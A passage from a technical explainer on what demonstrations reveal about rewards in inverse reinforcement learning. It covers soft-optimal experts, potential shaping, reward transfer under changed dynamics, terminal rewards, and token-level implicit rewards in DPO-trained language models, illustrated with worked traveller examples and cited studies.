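Suppose a traveller reaches a fork where the left road always brings a total reward of 1, while a fair coin decides whether the right road brings 4 or −4. The right road is worth 0 on average, so a soft-optimal traveller with λ = 1 goes left 73 per cent of the time. Under the repaired formula, the left trip has weight e¹ = 2.7 and the right trips have a combined weight of ½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴ = 27.3, which gives a 91 per cent chance of going right. The formula also implies that nearly all trips to the right bring 4, although the coin is fair.

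*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) traces this risk-seeking to how weakly the formula penalises reliance on luck. The penalty for an outcome with probability one half is only log 2, or about 0.69, which a large enough reward easily outweighs. Ordinary entropy over a whole trajectory has a related fault. It includes the environment's randomness, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Ziebart's later version uses causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the expert's own choices. The soft-optimal expert maximises reward plus causal entropy.

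In the counterexample from Kim and colleagues, an extreme case of the problem, the next state is always uniformly random and one state gives a reward 10 higher than the rest. With ten states, the expert spends a tenth of the time in the high-reward state whatever they do. But the repaired formula multiplies a trajectory's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for each visit to that state, so it predicts that the expert will be there 99.96 per cent of the time after the first step.

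In fact the expert chooses evenly among all actions. The expected next value is the same for every action, so the formula for the reward in Theorem 1 reduces to v(s) plus a constant. Since v can be any function of the state, so can the reward. The n free numbers therefore determine the entire reward, and the learner can infer nothing about which state is good, even from unlimited demonstrations.

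The mistake can go unnoticed even when the fit is good. Cao and colleagues consider a learner who uses the repaired formula but lets the reward vary freely with the time step, state and action. The best fit then matches the expert's trajectories perfectly, but the fitted reward is Q − V, the log-policy reward, up to a constant at each step. They argue that many IRL methods have tacitly assumed a myopic expert in this way. The fitted reward may not predict what the expert would do under different transitions.

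### When the reward depends only on the state

A learner who knows that the reward depends only on the state can rule out much of the family. If r(s, a) is the same for all actions, it cancels when we compare action a with some reference action b, and Theorem 1 leaves

λ [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)] = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] v(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some v satisfies this equation for every state and action. This gives n(k − 1) equations in only n unknowns, so for many policies no such v exists. We can therefore partly test the assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

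Suppose a traveller moves among three towns, A, B and C, and can go to any of them each day or stay put. The reward depends only on the current town. The equation then requires the odds of choosing A over B to be the same wherever the traveller starts. If the odds differ between towns, no state-only reward fits. If the traveller always chooses A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, then with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9,

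- v(A) − v(B) = ln(0.5/0.3)/0.9 = 0.57
- v(A) − v(C) = ln(0.5/0.2)/0.9 = 1.02

Every town offers the same choices afterwards, so the rewards differ by the same amounts, and the learner now knows the whole reward up to a constant. An optimal traveller would settle in A and never reveal whether B was better than C.

Corollary 3 gives the general condition for this success. If a state-only reward fits, it is unique up to a constant exactly when only constant functions of the state have an expected next value that never depends on the action, whatever the current state. Any other function with that property could be added to v without changing the expert's choices.

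The fork fails this test because a function can take one value at S and another at both L and R, and still give the two roads equal expected next values. The learner finds that r(L) − r(R) is 1.22, but not the reward at S or the common level of the two goals. In the random environment of Kim and colleagues, every function goes undetected, so assuming that the reward depends only on the state does not help.

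The actions must do more than lead to different consequences. Suppose one road leads to a middle town M, while the other leads to L or R on a coin toss. If L is worth 0, M is worth 1 and R is worth 2, the two roads are equally good, so the choice between them cannot reveal this pattern of values. Kang finds the same requirement for adversarial IRL, a method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's. When transitions are deterministic, the requirement is that shared starting points link all the states together.

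### What the learner must know about the noise

All the numbers so far assume λ = 1. The odds determine only the gap in Q divided by λ, so the same 75 per cent fits different gaps for different values of λ. The table also assumes that only the goals give reward.

| λ | Gap in Q at the fork | Payment at L minus payment at R | Chance of going left if L pays 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 95% |
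| 1 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 88% |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.44 | 82% |

Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows λ. Lazzati and Metelli do not, so their feasible set contains every reward that makes the policy soft-optimal for some positive λ. The scale of the reward is then unknown too, because doubling both the reward and λ leaves every choice probability the same.

The learner can predict behaviour in any new environment without knowing the scale, as long as λ is the same there, because doubling both the rewards and λ leaves the predictions unchanged. In the three towns, the gap between A and C is 1.79 times the gap between A and B whatever the scale. The scale matters when the learner introduces a payment of known size, as in the last column. Watching how the traveller responds to such a payment would reveal λ.

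The discount factor raises a similar problem. The learner divides the gap in Q by it to get the difference between the goals, so a discount factor of 0.5 would change that difference from 1.22 to 2.20. Abbring (2020) notes that choices do not identify the discount factor without further restrictions, and that empirical researchers usually fix it at some value.

Even when the learner knows λ, the expert has to make mistakes often enough for the learner to measure their frequency. With unlimited demonstrations, any positive λ produces enough mistakes. For the original destination traveller, whose gap in Q is 0.9, a λ of 0.1 means about one right turn for every 8,100 left turns, and a λ of 0.05 means about one for every 66 million. In any realistic record this traveller looks optimal, and the learner can again infer only the sign of the gap.

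Most importantly, how often the expert makes a mistake must depend on how much reward the mistake loses. Suppose a traveller always wants to go left but, through inattention, takes the wrong road on a quarter of trips, however much is at stake. A learner who assumes soft-optimality would infer a gap of 1.099 between the values of the two roads, whether the true gap was 0.01 or 1000. Even knowing the noise exactly does not remove the n free numbers. *Identification of discrete choice dynamic programming models with nonparametric distribution of unobservables* therefore fixes the reward of one option in advance. Under further conditions, the choices then identify the model without an assumed shape for the distribution of the shocks.

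## Which changes to the reward leave behaviour the same, and when do they matter?

Even when the expert is soft-optimal, demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined, so many rewards fit them equally well. Each of these rewards can be reached by changing the true reward in a way that leaves the expert's behaviour the same. Listing such changes therefore shows what demonstrations can't reveal, and Skalse and colleagues do this for several kinds of data. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, written r(s, a, s′), which adds a kind of ambiguity that rewards of the form r(s, a) don't have.

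### Constants, scale and order

The simplest change adds the same amount c to every reward. In a task that never ends, this leaves behaviour the same, because every discounted total rises by c/(1 − γ).

Multiplying every reward by a positive number keeps the best action best, so an optimal expert behaves as before. However, it can change how often a soft-optimal expert with a fixed λ chooses each action. For example, doubling the value of both of the destination traveller's goals raises the chance of going left from 71 to 86 per cent.

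Changing the rewards can change an optimal expert's behaviour even when their order stays the same. Suppose one road always gives a reward of 1, while a coin toss decides whether the other gives 0 or 3. The gamble's average reward is 1.5, so the expert takes it. Lowering the 3 to 1.5 keeps the rewards in the same order but reduces the gamble's average to 0.75, so the expert takes the sure road instead.

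### Potential shaping

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add small bonuses for progress, because a learner that receives nothing until it reaches a distant goal may take very long to find it. A careless bonus can backfire. If an agent gains something for every step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it may do best by walking back and forth forever. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) trace some well-known faults in such bonuses to their form, and identify a form that is always safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and set

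new reward = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays the gain back when it leaves. The proof adds up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … for the first n steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every other term except the first and last. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ takes only finitely many values. The return of every trajectory that starts at s₀ therefore falls by exactly Φ(s₀).

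Since this holds for every trajectory, it holds for every policy. V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s) for every action a, so the differences in Q between actions stay the same. The entropy bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward, so a soft-optimal expert also chooses as before.

At the fork, a potential of 1 at L and 0 elsewhere turns the destination reward into the scenery reward. The reward for taking the left road rises by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the reward at L falls from 2 to 1. Adding a constant c to the reward in an endless task is also potential shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

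The proof never uses the transition probabilities, so the rewrite is safe even if the designer doesn't know them. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change, apart from positive scaling, may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the task.

### Next states and lost margins

Suppose the left road leads to L nine times in ten and to R otherwise. The traveller chooses a road before knowing where it will lead, so only the road's average reward matters. Adding 1 to the reward for reaching L by this road and subtracting 9 from the reward for reaching R by it leaves that average the same, so nobody's choices change. Skalse and colleagues call any change to the reward that preserves these averages S′-redistribution. This includes any change to the reward for transitions that never happen.

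A much wider class of reward changes, which Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations, leaves an optimal expert's behaviour the same. For any function Ψ of the state, the new reward can be chosen so that the expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for the actions that were already optimal and is less than Ψ(s) for all others. These conditions are the Bellman equation for an optimal expert, so Ψ is the value function under the new reward and the set of optimal actions is unchanged. This is the earlier recipe for the feasible reward set, except that every suboptimal action must now be strictly worse. Raising the reward at L from 2 to 1000 is one example.

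| Change to the reward | Optimal expert's policy | Soft-optimal expert's policy, λ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The same constant everywhere, in an endless task | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Multiplication by a positive number | Stays the same | Can change |
| Potential shaping | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Redistribution over next states | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Larger or smaller losses from suboptimal actions | Stays the same | Can change |
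| Any change that keeps the rewards in order | Can change | Can change |

Skalse and colleagues prove that the list is complete for both experts. A soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, because its probabilities stay the same only if all the Q values in a state shift by the same amount. An optimal policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving changes, provided the expert sometimes takes each of the tied best actions. Recorded trips determine the reward slightly less precisely than the policy itself, because even a soft-optimal expert's trips contain no information about transitions that are unreachable from the starting states.

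### When the leftover ambiguity is harmless

Any remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer for the intended use. Skalse and colleagues use this test to order objects computed from the reward, which may be sources of data or intended uses. One object is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that give the same first object also give the same second. The ordering shows which data sources are more informative and which uses each source can support.

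In a fixed environment, the reward contains the most information, followed by the Q function, the soft-optimal policy, and the set of optimal policies. Each step down this list loses information that no later calculation can recover. But a learner who watches a soft-optimal traveller and only wants the best route through the same fork has enough information, since every reward that fits the data makes left the better road.

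Comparisons between pieces of behaviour can reveal more than demonstrations do. Suppose a person chooses between two pieces with odds equal to exp(β × difference in discounted reward), for a known β. A learner can ask the person to compare taking one step with taking none. If the person prefers the step with probability p, its reward is (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). Given a choice between taking the left road and stopping there, or not setting out, the scenery traveller with β = 1 would prefer the left road 71 per cent of the time. The destination traveller would be indifferent. If the learner could ask only about whole trips, the two travellers would give the same answers, because their total rewards for whole trips agree.

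Noiseless comparisons are less useful, for the same reason that a perfectly optimal expert reveals less. They give only the order of the outcomes, so someone who values three outcomes at 3, 1 and 0 gives the same answers as someone who values them at 1.5, 1 and 0, although the two should take different roads in the coin-toss example. According to Skalse and colleagues, most of the data sources they study are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, but noiseless comparisons are not enough in some tasks.

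Some sources are incomparable, meaning that each rules out changes to the reward that the other allows. For example, Q values rule out shaping but not redistribution, while the total rewards of whole episodes rule out redistribution but not all shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

### When the roads swap destinations

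The ordering assumes the environment stays fixed. Suppose two travellers both have λ = 1. The first gets 1.221 for reaching L, the second gets 1.099 for taking the left road, and neither gets any other reward. A potential of 1.221 at L turns the first reward into the second, since 0.9 × 1.221 = 1.099. Both travellers go left with probability 0.75.

If the roads swap destinations, the first traveller goes left with probability 0.25 and the second still with probability 0.75.

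This is consistent with the proof, which holds for any transition probabilities, because the proof covers bonuses that depend on the states where a move starts and ends. Potential shaping adds 1.099 to the reward for moving from S to L by either road. After the swap, the right road leads to L and gets the bonus, so the prediction correctly remains 0.25. A learner who stores the reward as r(s, a) instead attaches the bonus to the left road, and it stays there after the swap. On the original roads, nobody went left and arrived at R, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about whether the bonus would apply in that case.

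Skalse and colleagues prove a broader version for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, some reward fits the old data perfectly and has any chosen average in the new environment. Suppose the left road used to reach L nine times in ten and now does so half the time. Adding a reward of −2.5 for arriving at L by that road and 22.5 for arriving at R by it contributes an average of 0 under the old probabilities and 10 under the new ones. A solution always exists because there are two requirements and at least two numbers to adjust. The theorem doesn't apply to rewards of the form r(s, a), which can't be redistributed among next states, but the swapped roads show that shaping alone can cause problems there.

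The damage is limited in a single trip. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) gives a version that repeats forever without discounting. From a central state, one action leads to A and another to B. The agent receives a reward of 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. A shaped reward moves these amounts to the outward trip, giving 1 for the action that leads to A and −1 for the action that leads to B. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent that plans with the shaped reward keeps visiting B, and its total under the original reward falls without limit.

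### Assuming that only the state matters

Fu and colleagues proposed to avoid this by learning a reward that depends only on the state. Their method, adversarial IRL, repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. A classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. It gives each step the probability exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)) of coming from the expert, where f is a function it has to learn.
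3. The method rewards the policy for steps that the classifier attributes to the expert.
4. The policy improves under this reward, and the cycle starts again.

When the policy matches the expert, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere, so exp(f) = π(a | s). If f can be any function of the state and action, it therefore equals the log-policy reward, log π(a | s), which is enough for copying the expert but not for a new environment.

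Adversarial IRL therefore splits f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The last two terms have the form of potential shaping and are meant to absorb any shaping, leaving g as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward and h matches the value function, each up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and shared starting points link all the states together.

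They also state a converse, that a reward that gives the right behaviour under all transitions must depend only on the state. Their proof uses an action-dependent reward, as in the swap above. The converse is too strong for rewards that depend on the next state, because genuine potential shaping preserves behaviour under any transitions.

In 2018 Fu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks whose dynamics changed after training. In the first, a point moved through a small maze to a goal, and the route around the wall switched from the left to the right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then had to move with two front legs shrunk and disabled. For comparison, they transferred a policy trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method that uses a similar classifier but doesn't try to recover a reward. The scores are means over five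 runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Maze with the changed wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on the state | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward did nearly as well as the true one in the maze. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait it had never seen. However, it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. The other methods failed to move it forwards.

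Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. When the environment did not change, the state-only version scored 892 on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, against 1840 for the version whose reward could depend on actions. This is probably because the robot's standard reward penalises large actions, which a function of the state can't express. At the fork, a state-only learner would be wrong about the traveller who likes the left road.

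Random transitions cause a separate problem, because f then contains the value of the one next state that occurred instead of the average over possible next states. *Model-Based Reward Shaping for Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) learns a model of the transitions and replaces Φ(s′) with its expected value. The paper proves that this preserves the soft-optimal policy, and reports better results than earlier methods on simulated robots with random dynamics. But the shaping term then depends on the transition model, so anyone who moves the reward to a new environment has to recompute the term.

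### How far a reward carries without that assumption

If the reward may be any function of state and action, demonstrations from one expert in one environment can't guarantee that the learned reward will transfer exactly, even to arbitrarily small changes in the dynamics. Exact transfer would require knowing the true reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much reward the learner can lose when the dynamics change.

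All the shaping terms that are invisible in one environment form a flat subspace with one dimension per state. Changing the transitions tilts this subspace. If it doesn't move at all, everything that was invisible before stays harmless. The more it tilts, the more a previously invisible error can affect behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the tilt by the largest principal angle θ between the old and the new subspace, which generalises the angle between two lines. They prove that planning with the learned reward in the new environment loses at most

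(2/η) × max{2ε/σ, D² sin² θ}.

Here ε is how far the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, and D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards. The constants η and σ depend on the task and on the type of randomness in the expert's choices. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they don't change the second term. That term is small when the transitions have changed only slightly, because sin θ is at most proportional to the change. The bound is for the worst case, and it is loose for ordinary entropy, where the guaranteed value of σ shrinks exponentially as the expert looks further ahead.

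One of their examples shows how bad the second term can get. There are two states, and being in state 1 gives a reward of 1. In the original environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does, so the expert chooses at random. The true reward multiplied by −1 fits this behaviour perfectly. In a new environment where actions do matter, planning with the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in return, where collecting the reward at every step would give 10.

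Lazzati and Metelli respond to the same ambiguity by averaging over feasible rewards. They prove that for a soft-optimal expert who can reach every state, this average, or centroid, is log π(a | s), up to scale. Each feasible reward is the log-policy reward plus terms that depend on state values. These terms cancel in the average because their prior is symmetric between positive and negative state values.

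So averaging arrives at the same reward as the unrestricted form of adversarial IRL, with the same weakness in a new environment.

Lazzati and Metelli also compare their planner with a mimic in their simulations with reversed actions on a 10-by-10 grid. The mimic matches the expert's discounted share of time on each state-action pair as closely as the new dynamics allow. The two behave much alike, except that the mimic gives more weight to states where the expert spent more time.

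More recent experiments suggest that copying the expert can even beat planning with a reward learned in a single environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. When the training environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, planning with a reward learned in one of them gave a loss of 0.18, compared with 0.15 for behavioural cloning from one of them. When the differences were uneven, the losses were 0.24 and 0.20.

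Villin and colleagues explain the poor transfer with a bound that again has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but never affected behaviour in the old one, so more demonstrations from the old environment cannot reduce it. With the same 100 demonstrations spread over several environments, their best method reduced the first loss from 0.18 to 0.03.

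## What is revealed when all reward comes at the end?

Potential shaping moves reward to earlier or later steps, so the ambiguity shrinks if the learner knows when the reward arrives. A terminal reward arrives only when the episode ends, as in chess, where only the final result counts. A task can have a terminal reward because the expert cares only about the outcome, or because someone restated a running reward, which arrives along the way, as a single reward at the end.

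### Reading the reward off the last decision

Suppose L and R are end states, so that the trip stops on arrival and the traveller receives g(L) or g(R). The last action brings no reward of its own, so its Q is the discounted average of g over the end states it may lead to. For a soft-optimal expert, the log-odds of two actions a and b in the last state s therefore give

λ log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] g(s′)

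Cao and colleagues use the same equation for rewards that depend only on the state, with the value function as the unknown. Here the unknown is the reward, because nothing comes after the end state. With λ = 1, the traveller who goes left 75 per cent of the time again values L 1.22 more than R.

Whether such equations determine all of g depends on where the actions lead. If one road leads to M and another leads to L or R with equal probability, the odds of choosing one road over the other give only the difference between g(M) and the average of g(L) and g(R). A third road that leads only to L provides the missing equation. Suppose there is no discounting and a traveller takes the road to M 50 per cent of the time, the road to L or R 30 per cent and the road to L 20 per cent. The traveller then values M 0.92 more than L and 0.51 more than the average of L and R, so R is worth 0.11 less than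 M, even though no road leads only to R.

In general, the last decisions determine the end reward g up to an added constant if the only functions of the end state whose average is the same for every action are constant functions. The added constant cannot be determined when all episodes have the same length or there is no discounting, because it then adds the same amount to every episode's total reward.

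Earlier decisions can link end states that no single last decision compares. Suppose the left road ends at L, while the right road leads to a second fork between a café and a museum. If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the intermediate values cancel as before, which leaves

λ log P(trajectory) = g(end state) − V(start)

A traveller with λ = 1 who takes each road half the time, and chooses the café 80 per cent of the time at the second fork, ends up at L, the café and the museum with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. So L is worth ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 more than the café and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 more than the museum. The traveller takes the right road as often as the left, even though both of its destinations are worse, because a soft-optimal expert gets an entropy bonus for having a choice. For the same reason, the learner has to compare trajectories and not just outcomes.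 An end state with ten routes to it gets ten times as many visits as an equally good one with a single route.

An optimal expert's choices reveal only comparisons between rewards. A traveller who always goes to L never reaches the second fork, so the learner can't rank the café and the museum. If the expert chooses M for certain over a coin toss between L and R, then g(M) is at least the average of g(L) and g(R).

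### Moving a running reward to the end

Anyone can turn a running reward into a terminal one by including the history in the state. Each state then lists everything that has happened so far. The restated task pays nothing until the last step, T − 1, and then pays

γ^−(T−1) × (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1)),

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the original payments. The factor in front undoes the discounting on the late payment, so every trajectory keeps its total and the expert behaves as before. This is potential shaping, with a potential equal to minus the reward collected so far (rescaled in the same way) and zero at the end.

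At the fork, the history is just the road taken. In the original version, where the goals give their reward one step after arrival, the scenery traveller gets 0.9 for taking the left road and 1 at either goal. Moving the 0.9 one step later turns it into 1, so this traveller now gets 2 for reaching L by the left road and 1 for reaching R by the right road, the same rewards as the destination traveller.

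The restated reward is easier to identify because it contains less information. It records the total reward for each trip, but not which parts of the trip earned it. A learner who drops the history and makes the terminal reward depend only on the final place assumes that the roads carry no reward.

An expert who makes ten two-way choices in a row, with no randomness in the environment, can produce 1,024 trajectories. When the state includes the history, there are 2,046 separate step rewards. The policy gives 1,023 independent probabilities, just enough to determine the total reward of each trajectory up to a constant shared by all of them. This leaves 1,023 degrees of freedom in the step rewards undetermined, one for each point at which the expert makes a choice.

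When transitions are random, the expert's choices may still not reveal the total reward of each trajectory. If episodes begin in different states, each starting state may also have its own unknown constant in its totals. The expert doesn't choose where to start, so its choices need not show whether one starting state is better than another. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from a stronger kind of equivalence, in which the constant is the same for all starting states.

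### When the learner knows the final payment

Many tasks have both a running reward and a payment at the end. Cao and colleagues give the feasible rewards for a soft-optimal expert when the learner knows the terminal reward g and the running reward may change from step to step:

r(t, s, a) = λ log π_t(a | s) + v(t, s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(t+1, s′), with v(T, s) = g(s).

Here π_t is the policy at step t, and v(t, s) can be any number at every step before T.

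Knowing g helps with the last decision. Suppose L is worth 2 and R is worth 1, and the traveller goes left 75 per cent of the time. The gap in Q is then 1.10. The end states contribute 0.90, so taking the left road must itself be worth 0.20 more than taking the right.

The ambiguity returns one step earlier, because v(t, s) still acts as a free potential. With n states and T steps, there would be n(T + 1) free numbers if g were unknown. Knowing g removes only n of them, which is one eleventh in a ten-step task. Assuming that the running reward is the same at every step can remove many more.

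### Why the potential must be zero at end states

In an endless task, potential shaping is harmless because the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If an episode stops after n steps, this term remains and acts as an extra terminal reward.

In a version of the fork where L and R are end states, a traveller with λ = 1 goes left with probability 0.75. A potential of 2 at R and 0 elsewhere adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the reward for taking the right road. Q was 1.10 higher for left and is now 0.70 higher for right, so the probability of going left drops to 0.33. If the trip continued for one more step, leaving R would subtract 2 from the reward, and the traveller's behaviour would not change.

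Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero at terminal states. This follows from their definition of a terminal state as one that leads only to itself and gives no reward. Shaping would add γΦ(s) − Φ(s) for every step spent there, which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero. If the record continued forever, these later rewards would add up to −Φ(s) and cancel the bonus exactly, but a record that stops on arrival leaves them out.

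The rule also explains why a terminal reward is easier to identify than a running one. If end states could have any potential, shaping could turn any terminal reward into any other.

### Text that gets one score

Language models are a large real-world example. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a task whose state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and in which each action appends a token. Transitions are deterministic, and there is usually no discounting. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a task never visits the same state twice.

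In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare complete responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response one score. Training pays this score at the final token. It also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, often an earlier version of itself. This penalty changes the soft-optimal identity only slightly: β log(π/π_ref) replaces λ log π, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding up over a response gives

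β Σ log [π(token) / π_ref(token)] = score − V(prompt)

The left side is called the implicit reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, trains the model so that the implicit rewards match people's choices between two responses, without fitting a separate reward model. V(prompt) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.

If the trained model is soft-optimal, its probabilities therefore reveal the score of every complete response, up to one constant per prompt. Because of this constant, a negative implicit reward is not evidence of a bad response. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average implicit reward of the reference model's responses must become negative as the trained model moves away from it. In their 2024 experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell during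 training, while the gap between them grew.

### Splitting the score over tokens

The implicit reward has one term per token, so each term looks like the reward for that token. Developers would like such rewards because a single score doesn't show which part of a long response was good. In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues criticise existing methods for assuming that reward arrives only at the end of the sentence. *rePIRL* uses an IRL-based approach to learn rewards for the steps of a model's reasoning, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) splits the implicit reward into its terms to help score each token's risk.

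Rafailov and colleagues derive what each term contains:

β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the token's reward after potential shaping. If all reward comes at the end, every term before the last is the change in V, which measures how much the token improved or worsened the prospects for the rest of the response. That is useful to know, but the term would look the same if people valued the token for itself.

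Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" or "No" and then adds a full stop or an exclamation mark. The reference model chooses each option half the time, and β is 1. The trained model writes "Yes" 80 per cent of the time, and then adds a full stop 90 per cent of the time. All the splits below fit this behaviour, with V(prompt) set to zero.

| How the reward arrives | "Yes" | Then a full stop | Then an exclamation mark | Total for "Yes." | Total for "Yes!" |
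|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 0 | 1.06 | −1.14 | 1.06 | −1.14 |
| As the terms of the implicit reward | 0.47 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 1.06 | −1.14 |
| Mostly early | 1.06 | 0 | −2.20 | 1.06 | −1.14 |
| With the smallest sum of squares | −0.03 | 1.09 | −1.11 | 1.06 | −1.14 |

The full stop scores 2.20 higher than the exclamation mark in every row, because they are the two options at the last decision. The credit for "Yes", however, ranges from slightly negative to the whole total. This variation wouldn't affect which complete response is best, but it would matter if a length limit cut the response off after "Yes".

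A response-level reward can always be split across tokens in some way. Blondel and colleagues point out that the whole reward can go on the last step, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) decomposes response-level rewards into contributions from each token. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward if V is zero at terminal states, but they count two rewards as the same if they differ by potential shaping. So DPO can represent the class of rewards equivalent to the true token-level reward without revealing which of them is the true one.

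Rafailov and colleagues' best-known example is consistent with this. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The terms of the implicit reward changed mainly at the tokens with the errors. The model had learned which tokens spoil a summary, even though its training data compared only complete summaries. A terminal score would produce the same pattern, since an error lowers V as soon as it appears. They present the example as a qualitative result that needs larger studies.

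### Rewards read from a model's logits

A model's logits are the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities. Rafailov et al. and Blondel et al. both prove a one-to-one correspondence between token rewards and Q functions, with the logits serving as Q. Adding the same number to all the logits in one context changes the corresponding token reward but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two models with identical token probabilities can therefore have different token rewards, so the probabilities alone don't identify the token reward.

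Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply the formula to models trained to predict human text, treating the writers as soft-optimal experts. The reward they recover for a token is its log-probability plus a shaping term. Over a complete response, the shaping terms cancel except for a constant that depends only on the prompt. They state that even someone who knew the expert's policy fully could not approximate the true token reward, and they limit their accuracy guarantee to comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt. The bound on the error is proportional to the response's length and to the largest error in the model's log-probabilities.

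This was enough for good results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a method can choose the better of two responses. With a 7-billion-parameter model and no further training, the method chose correctly 70.2 per cent of the time. The best separately trained reward model in the comparison scored 70.1 per cent, and the best other training-free method 64.6 per cent. Its advantage came from chat, and other methods did better on mathematics, code and safety. Li and colleagues also used the reward to train a mathematics model, whose average score over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Neither result tests how the reward is split over tokens, because the better response and the optimal policy depend only on the total reward.

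*LC-ERD* (2026) describes the reward recovered from the logits as unique, but it is unique only in having the smallest norm among rewards that fit equally well. Minimizing the norm is a rule for choosing among those rewards, like the rules that pick one reward for an optimal expert. In the table, the split with the smallest sum of squares gives "Yes" almost no credit, although the trained model assigns it a much higher probability than "No".

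The split of credit among tokens can also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) learns a credit for each token while the model trains. In one run, only 33.6 per cent of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training were still in that fifth at the end. Some of this change is expected, since the model's scores for whole responses change too, but an early split is still a poor guide to the final one.

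More comparisons of complete responses would not determine the split. People would also have to judge unfinished responses, based only on what has been written so far. A rater who prefers "Yes" because it will probably lead to a good answer is again reporting V, mixed with whatever the token is worth in itself.

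## What does adding a transition or an action reveal?

An experimenter can add a transition, so that an action may lead somewhere new, or add a new action, such as leaving the task. Either change produces new behaviour to learn from, whereas moving the reward to the end of an episode does not.

Adding a transition or an action does not by itself identify the reward if the task never ends and every state-action pair may have its own reward. Cao and colleagues prove a formula for a soft-optimal expert that holds for any transition probabilities and leaves one free number per state. A new transition adds no independent choice probabilities. A new action in each of the n states adds n of them, but it also adds n unknown rewards, so n free numbers remain. At the fork, adding a third road with an unknown toll would show how often the traveller chooses it over the others, but not whether the toll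 or the destination is the reason.

Adding a transition or an action helps identify the reward when the learner also knows something about it. The learner may know the reward for one of the actions, that the reward depends only on the state, or that the reward function stays the same throughout a fixed-length episode.

### Watching the end approach

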